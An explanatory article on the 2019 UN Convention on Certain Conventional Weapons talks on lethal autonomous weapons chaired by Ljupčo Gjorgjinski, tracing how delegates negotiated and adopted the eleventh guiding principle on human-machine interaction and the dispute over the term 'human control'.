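# Ljupčo Gjorgjinski's 2019 chairmanship of the UN talks on autonomous weapons and the eleventh guiding principle

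## What did Gjorgjinski take over from the 2018 talks?

Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski is a North Macedonian diplomat who chaired the 2019 United Nations talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). He was then minister counsellor and chargé d'affaires (acting head) at his country's mission there. Under his chairmanship, the delegates kept ten principles from 2018 and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction. In November 2019, the states that had convened the talks endorsed all eleven.

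Those states had not agreed on a definition of LAWS. Campaigners and researchers usually use the term for weapons that can select and attack targets without the direct involvement of a human operator, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* by Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen.

### The treaty and its expert group

The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its bans and restrictions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, landmines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. States can add further protocols, so a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the form of a sixth. At the end of 2018 the CCW had 125 member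 states, called the High Contracting Parties. They make decisions at yearly meetings and at a larger Review Conference every fifth year.

States discussed autonomous weapons at informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Review Conference of December 2016 created a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Decision 1 in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) scheduled the group to meet for ten days in 2017, with Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador, as chair. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on such weapons, had reason to be pleased. It recalled in *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* that earlier expert groups under the CCW had led to negotiations on new protocols.

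The GGE's membership is "open-ended". All CCW states may take part, along with observer states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The group's mandate comes from recommendations that states had agreed earlier in 2016, and the High Contracting Parties repeated the wording in the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019). The group is to "explore and agree on possible recommendations" on options for dealing with LAWS, taking into account all past, present and future proposals. Delegates could therefore freely discuss a treaty, but they had no instruction to negotiate one.

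The GGE also works by consensus. The High Contracting Parties wrote this rule into its terms for 2018 in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). A text passes only if no state objects, so one delegation can strike out a sentence that all the others want. The wording that remains is what both the states developing such weapons and the states demanding a ban could accept. The group's report then goes to the High Contracting Parties, who also decide by consensus.

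### Ten "possible guiding principles"

Gill chaired one session in November 2017 and two in 2018, from 9 to 13 April and from 27 to 31 August. He was an engineer by training and had earlier taken part in discussions on the nuclear test-ban treaty. He took no side on what states should do about LAWS, saying in The Verge's *Inside the United Nations’ effort to regulate autonomous killer robots*, "I don't have a view on what option states should take."

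Near the end of the August session, Gill presented a draft report of the points on which states seemed to agree. According to Boulanin and colleagues, delegates then bargained hard for two days and produced a much shorter text. They disagreed over how prescriptive the language should be, whether human rights were relevant, and whether to discuss supposed benefits of LAWS. According to The Independent's *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting*, Russia, the United States and Israel wanted the report to reflect the benefits, while Austria and many Latin American countries wanted it to cover only the risks. The campaigner Noel Sharkey said the compromise removed the word "risks" but kept the risks themselves. The word still appears several times in the adopted report, so his description cannot apply to the whole document, but the paragraph introducing the principles does use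 "potential challenges" instead.

The ten principles appear in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). The letters here follow the 2019 list, in which the new principle is (c) and the eight principles after it each moved down by one. Article 36 (2019), a disarmament organisation, noted that principle (c) was the only addition to the 2018 list.

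Principle (a) is that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how parties may fight an armed conflict, continues to apply fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS. Among other things, IHL obliges an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions. The delegations did not dispute any of this, but they disagreed about whether existing law is enough. Principle (h) is that states should consider using autonomous weapons technology to uphold compliance with IHL. The United States had submitted a paper on the technology's humanitarian benefits. Delegates also heard about an underwater vessel under development that would compare sonar readings with a ship registry and hold back or divert its torpedoes if it found a civilian ship.

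Two of the ten principles concern human responsibility and accountability. Under (b), humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this across the weapon's whole life cycle. Under (d), states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using any emerging weapon, including by operating it within a responsible chain of human command and control. Neither principle specifies what a person must know, approve or be able to stop at the moment of an attack. Most delegations treated human control as the core concept of the debate, but none of the ten principles requires human control over a weapon's choice of targets. The nearest phrase, the chain of human command and control in (d), describes a military hierarchy.

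Principles (e), (f) and (g) deal with checks before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Under principle (e), a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This weapons review follows Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and the principle's opening words, "in accordance with States' obligations", tie it to duties that a state already has. Delegates also asked whether a system that goes on learning needs a fresh review each time it changes itself, which the principle does not address. Under principle (f), states should consider physical security, protection against hacking and false data, and the danger that terrorists acquire the weapons or that the weapons spread. Principle (g) makes risk assessment and mitigation part of design, development, testing and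 deployment.

The remaining three principles set limits on the debate. Under (i), policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology, or treat a machine as a person. Under (j), nothing done within the CCW should hamper progress in peaceful autonomous technologies or access to them. Principle (k) describes the CCW as "an appropriate framework" for the subject, one that seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian considerations. Principle (k) matters politically because some campaigners already wanted willing states to look for a forum where no single government could block them.

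Only (b), (d) and (e) use the word "must". The other principles use "should" or state a position. Under the clause that precedes the list, states affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Accepting the list therefore did not commit supporters of a treaty to the view that principles were sufficient, or opponents to the view that any of them would later become a rule. The word "possible" in the title had the same effect. In his summary of the debate, which he attached to the report on his own responsibility, Gill recorded that delegations valued the principles as an "early harvest" that they could update as the work went on.

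### Six touch points between people and machines

The 2018 group went further on human-machine interaction in its discussions than in its principles. In April Gill showed delegates a chart, the "sunrise slide", with four points at which people can shape or direct a weapon. Some delegations wanted to add a stage at either end, and the final report has six, numbered from 0 to 5:

- **0, political direction before development.** A government sets its policy and decides what sort of weapon to seek.
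- **1, research and development.** Engineers write and train the software, and can build in the means for a person to intervene.
- **2, testing, evaluation and certification.** Testers establish how the weapon behaves and whether armed forces can use it lawfully.
- **3, deployment, training, command and control.** Operators learn the system's limits, and commanders define its mission.
- **4, use and abort.** Operators activate the weapon, monitor it and, where the design allows, stop it.
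- **5, assessment after use.** People establish what happened and who answers for it, which may depend on the weapon having recorded its actions.

Some delegations liked the scheme because they doubted that any single test, such as a "human in the loop", could capture the human role. They argued that spreading human control over several stages did not dilute responsibility, since accountability applies at each one.

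One delegation presented an existing weapon that illustrates the difficulty with this argument. It is an anti-tank artillery system whose warhead carries two munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that scan an area 200 metres across. If the sensors detect a target, the munition strikes; if not, it destroys itself. The human role ends with the choice of the target area, and nobody can abort the attack once the munitions are released. The system had been in service for fifteen years and had passed weapons reviews in two states, and the presenter argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than an ordinary explosive warhead. The weapon counts as controlled if the human decisions at points 1 to 3 are enough, but not if a person must choose each target or be able to call off the attack.

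States did not resolve that difference in 2018, and they could not agree on how to describe the human role either. Gill drew up a menu of terms from the debate, with four verbs such as "maintaining" and "ensuring", six qualifiers such as "meaningful" and "appropriate", and eight nouns such as "participation", "control" and "judgment". These terms can be combined into 192 phrases.

### Four policy options

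The delegates also discussed what to do about LAWS, and the United Nations report of 2018 sets out four options.

The most demanding proposal was a legally binding instrument. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate one that would ensure meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions, chiefly the selection and attack of targets. Boulanin and colleagues count 28 states that had by then indicated support for a binding instrument, 25 of them CCW members. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, also favoured one. Supporters differed on what the treaty should cover. China, the only permanent member of the Security Council to back a ban, would have prohibited the use of LAWS but not their development or production. Its proposal covered only systems with five listed characteristics, including that nobody could stop an attack after activation.

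France and Germany instead proposed a non-binding political declaration on matters such as human control and accountability. They presented it as a compromise that would send a signal while leaving time for longer deliberation. Some delegations would have accepted it as an interim step towards a treaty. A third approach was to apply existing law better through weapons reviews, the exchange of good practice and further work on the human-machine interface.

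The fourth option was to take no new legal measures, since its supporters held that IHL already covers LAWS in full. Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States leaned towards this option and called concrete action premature. Russia and the United States also objected to starting negotiations before states had a working definition and a shared understanding of the problem. Austria and its allies saw the same uncertainty as a reason to start negotiating, because they feared that technology would outpace the talks. None of the four options had consensus, though the report records a feeling that they were not necessarily mutually exclusive.

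### The decision of November 2018

The GGE recommended meeting for another ten days in 2019. The recommendation did not include the mandate Germany had wanted, focused on "exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document", or the mandate to negotiate a treaty that Austria, Brazil and Chile had wanted.

When the High Contracting Parties met from 21 to 23 November 2018, nobody objected to continuing the talks. Wareham (2018), in *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, thanked the chair on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots for a "substantive outcome". States disagreed about how many days the talks should last. Some asked for twenty, others pointed to the cost of sending delegations, and Russia insisted on seven. Russia had let a recommendation of ten days pass in August, in a group that adopts its reports by consensus. But the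 recommendation was not binding, and Russia could again withhold its agreement in November. The meeting settled on seven days. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, complained that ten days and a weak mandate had already been the bare minimum.

The same decision named Gjorgjinski as chair. A year earlier the High Contracting Parties had kept Gill as chair without giving up the principle that the post should rotate among regions. Gjorgjinski had advised his country's president on information policy and managed development projects for the United Nations, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Gjorgjinski, Ljupco Jivan*. In December 2018 he chaired the annual meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention. The decision split his seven days of talks on LAWS into sessions of five and two days, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled for 25 to 29 March and 20 to 21 August 2019.

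## How did the chair get a consensus report in 2019?

Gjorgjinski had only two days in August to get every delegation to agree on a report, so he did most of the drafting before the session opened. He gave delegates written questions in March, turned their answers into draft conclusions, and tried out successive drafts at informal meetings in May, June and August. Delegates adopted a text on 22 August that left out several disputed passages, and he later included some of that material in a summary under his own name.

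### An agenda built on questions

Gjorgjinski recalled in the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) that delegations had asked at the start of the year for talks among governments that would lead to an outcome. He responded by dropping the general debate, the opening round in which delegations usually read out prepared positions. He kept the previous two years' agenda items, which covered the characteristics of the weapons, the human element in the use of force, military applications and policy options.

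He also added an item on the challenges the technology might pose to IHL. He took the idea from the phrase "potential challenges" in the opening paragraph of the 2018 principles, so every state had already accepted the topic in writing, including those that thought existing law was sufficient.

The questions caused the first argument of the March session. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), a series of daily reports on the talks, describes a proposal on the opening morning to strike them from the programme of work because they would take time from substantive discussion. The same proposal would have shortened the discussion of the human element. Someone then suggested a footnote saying that the questions were only the chair's and needed no consensus. One delegation rejected that too, and wanted them moved to a separate paper. The questions were kept and guided the sessions that week,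 and the final report reproduces them in an annex.

### The answers in March

Gjorgjinski began with existing weapons, such as air-defence systems, mines, and loitering weapons, which circle over an area until they find a target. He asked how much people are involved when armed forces use them. Russia answered that the person who plans an operation decides whether and how to use the weapon. It argued that automation makes strikes more accurate, and that automated systems now in service should not fall into a special category that needs restrictions. Australia described a "system of control" with checks at every stage from design to use. Japan replied that a fully autonomous lethal weapon allows no meaningful human control.

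That afternoon he asked whether autonomy is an attribute of a whole weapon or of its separate tasks, according to Digital Watch. Delegations that took up the question said a weapon could be autonomous in one function, such as navigation, and not in another, such as choosing targets. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that states generally agreed to concentrate on the selection and attack of targets. They also agreed that autonomy is a spectrum, with no clear line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons.

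Delegations had more trouble with the characteristics that matter for IHL. India suggested the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission independently. Costa Rica and Peru found this too restrictive, and it would exclude a weapon that picks its own targets by fixed rules. Some delegations wanted at least a working definition before going further. Others pointed out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define a nuclear weapon.

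On the second day, delegates reached the new agenda item. Digital Watch reports that the chair asked whether autonomy in selecting and attacking targets makes it harder for commanders and soldiers to apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The United States again pointed to the technology's humanitarian benefits and said it could also make possible violations easier to investigate. Brazil feared that LAWS would weaken the idea that people answer for their own actions and choices. The campaign group Human Rights Watch argued that LAWS would breach the Martens clause, a rule that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

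He also asked what weapons reviews could contribute. The European Union and the Netherlands wanted states to be more open about their reviews and to share good practice. Austria doubted that this would be enough, because each state reviews weapons at its own discretion and the reviews do not produce international standards. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, added that reviewers may struggle to assess functions that depend on machine learning.

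The next day, according to Digital Watch, one delegation gave the example of testing a radar that traces incoming mortar fire to its source so that artillery can fire back. The radar found targets quite well, but it had difficulty telling types of ammunition apart and sometimes raised false alarms. The delegation argued that testers had measured these errors and could keep them within a tolerable limit. Another delegation answered that most fighting now takes place in cities full of civilians, where it would be extremely hard for an automated system to comply with IHL without human oversight.

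### Portugal's proposal

The GGE discussed policy options on the third day, with the four from 2018 still under consideration. Portugal proposed a fifth, a legally non-binding document that would compile the law that already applies to LAWS and set out good practices for states. The model was the Montreux Document of 2008, which explains how existing international law applies to private military and security companies in armed conflict.

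States that consider IHL sufficient could accept the proposed compilation of it without conceding that anything was missing, and states that want a treaty would at least get a written account of what the law requires. But the compilation would not have settled whether the law needs additions, and Gjorgjinski noted that it might resemble the code of conduct that other delegations had already suggested. He listed it among the points not yet ready for consensus.

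Delegates spent the last two days of the session on Gjorgjinski's short summaries of the discussion under each agenda item. Ray Acheson follows the talks for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. In *Preventing a march toward dystopia*, Acheson (2019) complained that the summaries were no basis for a treaty, a declaration or any other measure. The summaries did bring out differences. One state rejected public conscience as a limit on weapons technology, and another saw no relevance in human rights. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), Wareham praised the way Gjorgjinski had chaired the week and said that having a text had focused the discussion, though she thought it a shame that the texts were "merely summaries".

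### Four informal meetings

Gjorgjinski then held four informal meetings. The first lasted all day on 15 May, according to the United Nations registration page (2019), and the United Nations page for the second lists a full day on 28 June. Two three-hour meetings followed in August. The United Nations called the first of these, on the afternoon of 15 August, a "multi-stakeholder consultation", and its timetable for 19 August lists the last meeting from noon to 3pm, the day before the formal session. These two full days and two half days match the three days of informal sessions that Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin count. With the seven formal days, they made up the ten days that the GGE had originally asked for.

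France complained that the extra days, unlike formal ones, took place outside the official agenda and without language support, so delegations did not have the same chance to attend or to speak in the language they preferred. *This cannot be kicked down the road any further* (Acheson, 2019) reports that Russia did not attend at all. More than fifty states attended in June, but a government that had stayed away could still object to whatever they worked out.

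The structure of the drafts changed from one meeting to the next. In the May non-paper, Gjorgjinski arranged his conclusions as sub-points under the ten existing principles, which tied each new statement to wording that states had already accepted. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to CCW informal consultation, 15 May* (2019) dates this draft to 7 May. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* gives 19 May, but the earlier date fits better with Gjorgjinski's recollection that he sent the draft out before the meeting.

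In his June non-paper, Gjorgjinski proposed turning some of the points into new guiding principles. He also recommended working groups and two more years of talks to "work towards developing a framework". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) objected to nearly all of this. Wareham said that working groups had been useful when states were negotiating a treaty's text, and asked what the groups would do now if the goal was unclear. She also asked why delegates should discuss best practices for weapons that, by the CCW's own account, did not yet exist.

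Gjorgjinski circulated further versions on 9 and 19 August. By then the recommendations called for thirty days of meetings over two years, and for the "clarification and development of normative and operational frameworks". Acheson called the wording "constructive ambiguity". Supporters of a ban could read "framework" as a treaty, while others could read it as political guidelines or something weaker. The United States objected because it was convinced that the word could only mean a treaty. The phrase survived in a more cautious form, "aspects of the normative and operational framework", which Gjorgjinski later described as "a hard-won space for consensus among many policy options".

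Campaigners disliked the vagueness for the opposite reason. At the meeting on 19 August, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a member of the Campaign, asked for a legally binding instrument as the stated goal. Its vice-chair, Peter Asaro, said the principles were meant to guide the discussions and "were never meant to be a goal or outcome" (ICRAC, 2019).

### The night of 21 August

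Delegates began discussing the draft as soon as the formal session opened on Tuesday 20 August. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists 31 speakers on the conclusions that day, beginning with Russia. According to Acheson, Russia brought a long list of changes. It objected to mentioning any international law other than IHL and tried to delete the references to human control, ethics and morality. It also wanted the text to deal with specific weapon systems instead of "emerging technologies", the term the CCW had used for years.

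Earlier drafts had divided the next two years' work into legal, technological and military streams and suggested subjects for each. Acheson (2019) reports in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* that the subjects were cut from the text on Tuesday night. According to Gjorgjinski, many delegations liked the idea of separate streams but could not agree on the details. They settled for giving each aspect some of the official meeting days. The European Union had wanted states to agree in advance on the themes and possible results of each stream.

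Wednesday's talks ran into the next morning. Russia repeatedly insisted that autonomy is not a key characteristic of LAWS, arguing that it is not necessarily a problem and that many existing weapons have it. Acheson called this "rather surreal", and Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, who rely on Acheson's report for the episode, write that Russia's insistence frustrated other delegations. The position was consistent with Russia's view in 2018, when it wanted the GGE to consider future systems with advanced artificial intelligence and leave aside highly automated weapons already in use. If autonomy were the defining characteristic, rules on LAWS could cover the weapons Russia wanted to exclude.

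Russia spoke five times in the last round on the conclusions, more than any other delegation, and Costa Rica spoke four times. The meeting ended at 03:08 on Thursday 22 August. By then the report no longer used "human control" as a term in its own right, and delegates had left it to the High Contracting Parties to decide in November on the number of future meeting days and the word "development".

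The passage on algorithmic bias was shorter too. In March, delegates had discussed how bias can enter a system at any stage of its development, and Gjorgjinski had warned about training data that nobody has reviewed. A weapon that learned from skewed data might misjudge who is a civilian, which would make bias a question of IHL as well as fairness. An earlier draft of the report had specified that bias in data sets "may diminish, perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias". The adopted version mentions possible bias in the data sets and leaves out the rest.

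### What the report records as agreed

The United Nations issued the final report on 25 September. Its conclusions follow the agenda, and the first four subjects each take up a pair of paragraphs:

| Subject | Agreed as worded | Needs further work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenges to IHL | 17 | 18 |
| Characteristics of the weapons | 19 | 20 |
| The human element | 21 | 22 |
| Military applications | 23 | 24 |

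This division is Gjorgjinski's own reading, from his summary. States adopted the whole report by consensus, so they also accepted the paragraphs in the right-hand column, but as a list of open questions. Paragraph 22, for instance, calls for more clarity on the type and degree of human responsibility, judgement or control that any future instrument would require. A government can cite it to show that the question matters, but it doesn't support any particular answer.

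The GGE did not choose among the policy options in paragraph 25. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting* found that they fell into the same four categories as in 2018.

Gjorgjinski put much of the remaining material into the chair's summary, which he issued on 8 November as an addendum to the report. No delegation had to approve it, so he could include disputed arguments, which he usually attributed to "some", "several" or "many" delegations. The summary includes Portugal's proposal, calls for a moratorium on developing and using autonomous weapons, and a disagreement about whether such weapons make war more likely. Several delegations feared that governments would use force more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Others replied that a state that had lost only machines would feel less pressure to strike back at once.

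### Complaints about the chair

Acheson accused Gjorgjinski of treating military powers better than other states. When Russia asked for changes in every paragraph of the conclusions and recommendations, he had the document projected on a screen with the edits marked. When Ireland and South Africa asked why the fuller wording on bias had gone, although nobody had objected to it, he dismissed the question without discussion. Acheson also thought Gjorgjinski applied different standards to different subjects. He defended the passages on weapons reviews by saying they had wide support, but he did not restore "human control", which Acheson thought had at least as much.

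Other participants were more appreciative. The European Union's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a statement for the first day of the August session, commended his "leadership and innovative approach" and supported his plan for thirty more days. This was before the late-night bargaining. Five days earlier, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) had thanked him for a draft that catered to the diversity of views, but in the same statement it called the draft's proposals inadequate.

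Russia received so much attention largely because the report needed consensus. Russia had missed the informal meetings, so Gjorgjinski still had to find out which words it would accept, and a marked-up text on a screen was a practical way to do that. Ireland and South Africa had the same veto, but if they had used it, they would have lost the whole report over one passage. Russia didn't get everything it wanted either, since the report still refers to ethics and to international law beyond IHL.

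The rule explains the cut to the bias passage less well, if Acheson is right that no state had opposed the passage. Gjorgjinski gave no reason for the cut in his summary. He did include the fuller wording there, with its reference to gender and racial bias, and added that such bias could affect compliance with IHL. He presented this as a question delegates had raised, so Ireland and South Africa got their language into the record of the talks but not into the text states had agreed.

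## What does the eleventh principle say, and what does it require?

Delegates inserted the eleventh principle third in the list, as (c), straight after the principle on human responsibility, so the principles lettered (c) to (j) in 2018 became (d) to (k). In papers written before August 2019, "principle (c)" means the one on accountability, which is now (d).

In principle (c), states agreed that human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of autonomous weapons complies with international law, and that the kind and amount of interaction should depend on the circumstances and the weapon. They did not specify anything that a person must do.

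### The wording

Delegations already knew the phrase "human-machine interaction", because the GGE had used it in the title of an agenda item since 2018. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, many states also referred in 2019 to the six touch points from 2018, and "human-machine interaction" became an umbrella term for "elements of control and judgement". On 20 August the European Union asked for additional principles, "particularly on human-machine interaction".

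This interaction "may take various forms". An operator who approves each target interacts with a weapon, and so does an engineer who writes its software or a commander who limits where it can fly. States did not rank these forms or rule any out. In Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Richard Moyes found little guidance here beyond the fact that some interaction will occur.

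The interaction may also take place "at various stages of the life cycle of a weapon", but not necessarily all of them. A state could argue that thorough testing and a careful choice of target area are enough, and that nobody needs to watch the weapon after launch. Moyes found a possible limit in the principle's second sentence. If people must take the operational context into account, at least some of the interaction should happen when they can know that context. But he added that "operational context" could mean the setting of one attack or something as broad as use at sea, which an engineer could plan for years ahead.

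Interaction "should ensure" compliance with "applicable international law, in particular IHL", wording that leaves room for human rights law without mentioning it. "Ensure" sets a high standard, because interaction that only makes lawful use more likely would not meet it. But "should" is weaker than the "must" in principles (b), (d) and (e), and the subject of the sentence is the interaction, so the duty does not fall on any named government, commander or operator.

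Under the second sentence, states should weigh several factors when determining the "quality and extent" of the interaction, including the operational context and the features and abilities of the weapon "as a whole". The list is open, so states can add other factors. The words "as a whole" suggest that a state should consider the sensors, the warhead and the link to the operator as well as the targeting software.

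The phrase echoes paragraph 23(h) of the 2018 UN report, in which states said it would be useful to keep working towards shared understandings of the "extent and quality" of human-machine interaction in each phase of a weapon's life. A year later, they agreed that the extent and quality of this interaction depend on several factors, and named two. Paragraph 23(f) of the 2018 report also said that human responsibility could extend, where feasible, to intervening in a weapon's operation if IHL required it, but principle (c) does not mention intervention.

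### The dispute over "human control"

Most states would have preferred the term "human control", which Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin say has been used most often since the debate began. Austria, Brazil and Mexico wanted ethics to shape the human role alongside legal and military considerations. In their view, ethics requires a person to take a direct part in decisions to use force.

The United States' working paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) makes the fullest case against the term. Since 2012, US policy has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The paper argues that judgement and control are different. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still approve its suggested strikes by reflexively pressing a button, with little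 or no judgement. The paper also argues that taking control away from people can serve their intentions, giving the example of a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger is past.

The United States also argued that no single level of human involvement suits every case. Defensive systems such as Phalanx, which shoots down incoming missiles, work faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. The United States opposed new international standards on human-machine interaction because technical progress might soon make them obsolete.

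The button example shows that control without judgement is not enough, but it does not show that judgement alone is enough. Wareham (2019), in *Be bolder to prevent a future of killer robots*, preferred "human control" because it covers both judgement and actions. A commander may judge a situation well at launch but lack the ability to act when it changes, and the term "human judgement" does not cover that ability.

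Australia objected that people could interpret "control" in different and even contradictory ways. It offered its own "system of control", the chain of checks from design to use that it had described in March. Moyes, who also saw this approach in British papers, thought it buried the problem in bureaucratic procedures that governments assert are effective. The United Kingdom, Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg suggested compromise terms, including human supervision, involvement and authority.

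Acheson reports that in August the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to every reference to human control and did not want the term in the new principle. Acheson found France's position strange, since its armed forces minister had said that year that France would not entrust life and death to a machine that could "escape any form of human control". But a government can, without contradiction, reject weapons that nobody controls at all and refuse a text that might oblige it to show how much control it has over each weapon.

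At the informal meeting on Monday 19 August, ICRAC complained that the draft did not mention human control. Gjorgjinski tabled a new version that night, and according to Acheson its plan for the next two years included reaching common understandings of human control. On Tuesday, in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Options for the Way Forward* (2019), Wareham welcomed this "new reference" in paragraph 24(d) of the draft. Russia tried to delete all references to human control the same day, and the report that delegates adopted early on Thursday had none.

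Acheson writes that the term was deleted early and that Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried unsuccessfully to restore it. It was therefore most likely deleted during the redrafting on Tuesday night or Wednesday, well before the final hours. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that it was deleted because the United States insisted, and that Brazil and Costa Rica criticised the deletion.

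Paragraph 24(d) was about future work, so its supporters lost a commitment to discuss human control. None of these accounts places the term "human control" in a draft of principle (c). In the early hours of Thursday, the American delegation said it was open to discussing the concept later. Austria, Germany, Brazil and Chile replied that they expected it to be a main subject in 2020.

Even if principle (c) had included the term, it would not have set a minimum, because the term's supporters disagreed about what it meant. In his summary for the United Nations, Gjorgjinski recorded that some delegations wanted direct human control in both the design and use of a weapon. But delegations differed on whether a person must supervise the weapon in real time, which many existing weapons do not allow. Several thought control depended on being able to intervene after activation, while others answered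 that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene. The term would have given supporters of a treaty agreed wording to build on, but they would still have had to negotiate its meaning.

### One munition in two places

An invented example shows what a state has to weigh under principle (c). Suppose a munition circles inside an area for up to an hour, searches for the signal of one type of military radar, and dives at the source. An operator sets the area and the time limit before launch, and can call the munition off as long as the radio link holds. A commander wants to use it against a radar on a warship in the open sea, and later against the same type of radar on a truck in a town.

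| What the state should consider | Open sea | Town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context: who is near the radar | The warship's crew; no other ship for 80 km | Residents, traffic and a school |
| Context: how fast this can change | Over hours | Within minutes, as the truck moves or lessons end |
| Weapon: what the sensor detects | The radar | The radar, but not the people around it |
| Weapon: the link to the operator | Clear | Buildings may block it |

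In both places the radar is a military target and the munition recognises it equally well. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, distinguishes reliability from predictability in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). Reliability concerns how often a system fails, and predictability concerns how it will perform in a particular situation. Over the town, the munition can be perfectly reliable and still have unpredictable results, because the harm depends on where the truck is when the munition dives.

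The ICRC concluded that people need more direct control as the task and the environment become more complex. It also found that limits on the task, place and time make the consequences easier to foresee. Over the town, the commander could restrict the munition to one car park, cut the hour to five minutes, have an operator check a camera image before each dive, or choose another weapon. An operator watching a screen is only a partial safeguard. The ICRC warns that people may trust the machine too much or not know enough about what is happening around it.

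Conditions at sea are simpler, but a ceasefire can begin within an hour. The United States gives this example in its paper, where an attack on an authorised target counts as "unintended" if the facts have changed significantly since a person authorised it. American policy therefore requires such weapons to finish an attack within the time the commander intended or, if they cannot, to stop or seek further human input.

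Principle (c) gives a state reasons to treat the town differently from the sea, but doesn't specify how differently. One state might decide that a five-minute limit was enough over the town, while another might require an operator to approve every dive. Both could truthfully say they had considered the context and the weapon. At sea, a state could decide that nobody needed to supervise the munition.

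If the five-minute limit failed and the attack killed many civilians, the state might well have broken IHL. The case against the state would rest on the rules on proportionality and precautions, which already applied before 2019. Principle (c) would add little.

### A placeholder

Moyes called principle (c) a useful addition, but "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". He valued that it connects human-machine interaction with legal compliance.

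Moyes's comments on the neighbouring principles (b) and (d) suggest what that further work would have to cover. An armed force could authorise a weapon with so much freedom of action that its commander is formally accountable but not reasonably responsible for the result. He feared that armed forces would gradually get used to this, until responsibility was spread so widely that nobody held it. Principle (c) allows states to spread human control over several stages, an approach some delegations had defended in 2018, without specifying who is responsible at each one.

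The ICRC responded more warmly. Its statement to the November meeting, *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019), welcomed the new principle and thanked Gjorgjinski for successfully guiding the work. But it said that states still had to agree on the elements of human control that law and ethics require when a weapon selects and attacks targets. It asked about the choices that principle (c) leaves to each state: whether to limit the weapons' tasks, area and time in operation, and whether to have them supervised by someone who can switch them off.

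### Later attempts to specify the interaction

In the SIPRI study *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) looked for the required interaction in existing law. They found no general answer in IHL but derived three conditions for lawful use. The people responsible must be able to reliably foresee the weapon's effects, manage its operation to keep those effects lawful, and trace what happened back to a person or a state. In the invented example, the munition over the town could fail the first two conditions because the operator may not know who will be near the truck and may lose the link.

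How states meet these conditions depends on how they interpret IHL. On one interpretation, it regulates effects, so armed forces may use any combination of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. On the other, IHL also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves, so even a machine that always produced lawful results would not be enough. States could agree on principle (c) without choosing between these interpretations, because "compliance" can mean either. Boulanin and colleagues proposed that states divide the question into four parts: who must comply, what they must do, how long before an attack they may do it, and how far away from the attack they may be.

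In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Puscas (2022) examined the equipment operators use to monitor and direct a weapon. She sets out three ways to exercise control, which SIPRI and the ICRC had proposed in 2020. People can limit the weapon itself, such as its types of target; limit the environment where they use it; or interact with it during use, such as by supervising it. Only the third counts as "human-machine interaction" in this scheme, whereas in principle (c) the term covers the weapon's whole life cycle. Puscas also treats human control as a critical concept that emerged in principle (c), although the diplomats had kept the words "human control" out of it.

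Her findings count against relying too heavily on the third way. An operator needs a usable interface and good training, and both become harder to provide as weapons gain autonomy. Operators may trust a system too much or too little, and this gets worse if the system keeps learning after they have trained on it. Designers can add displays that explain the software's reasoning, but these give the operator more to interpret and can themselves weaken control. A state could therefore have little control over a weapon even if it put a person in front of a screen and claimed plenty of interaction.

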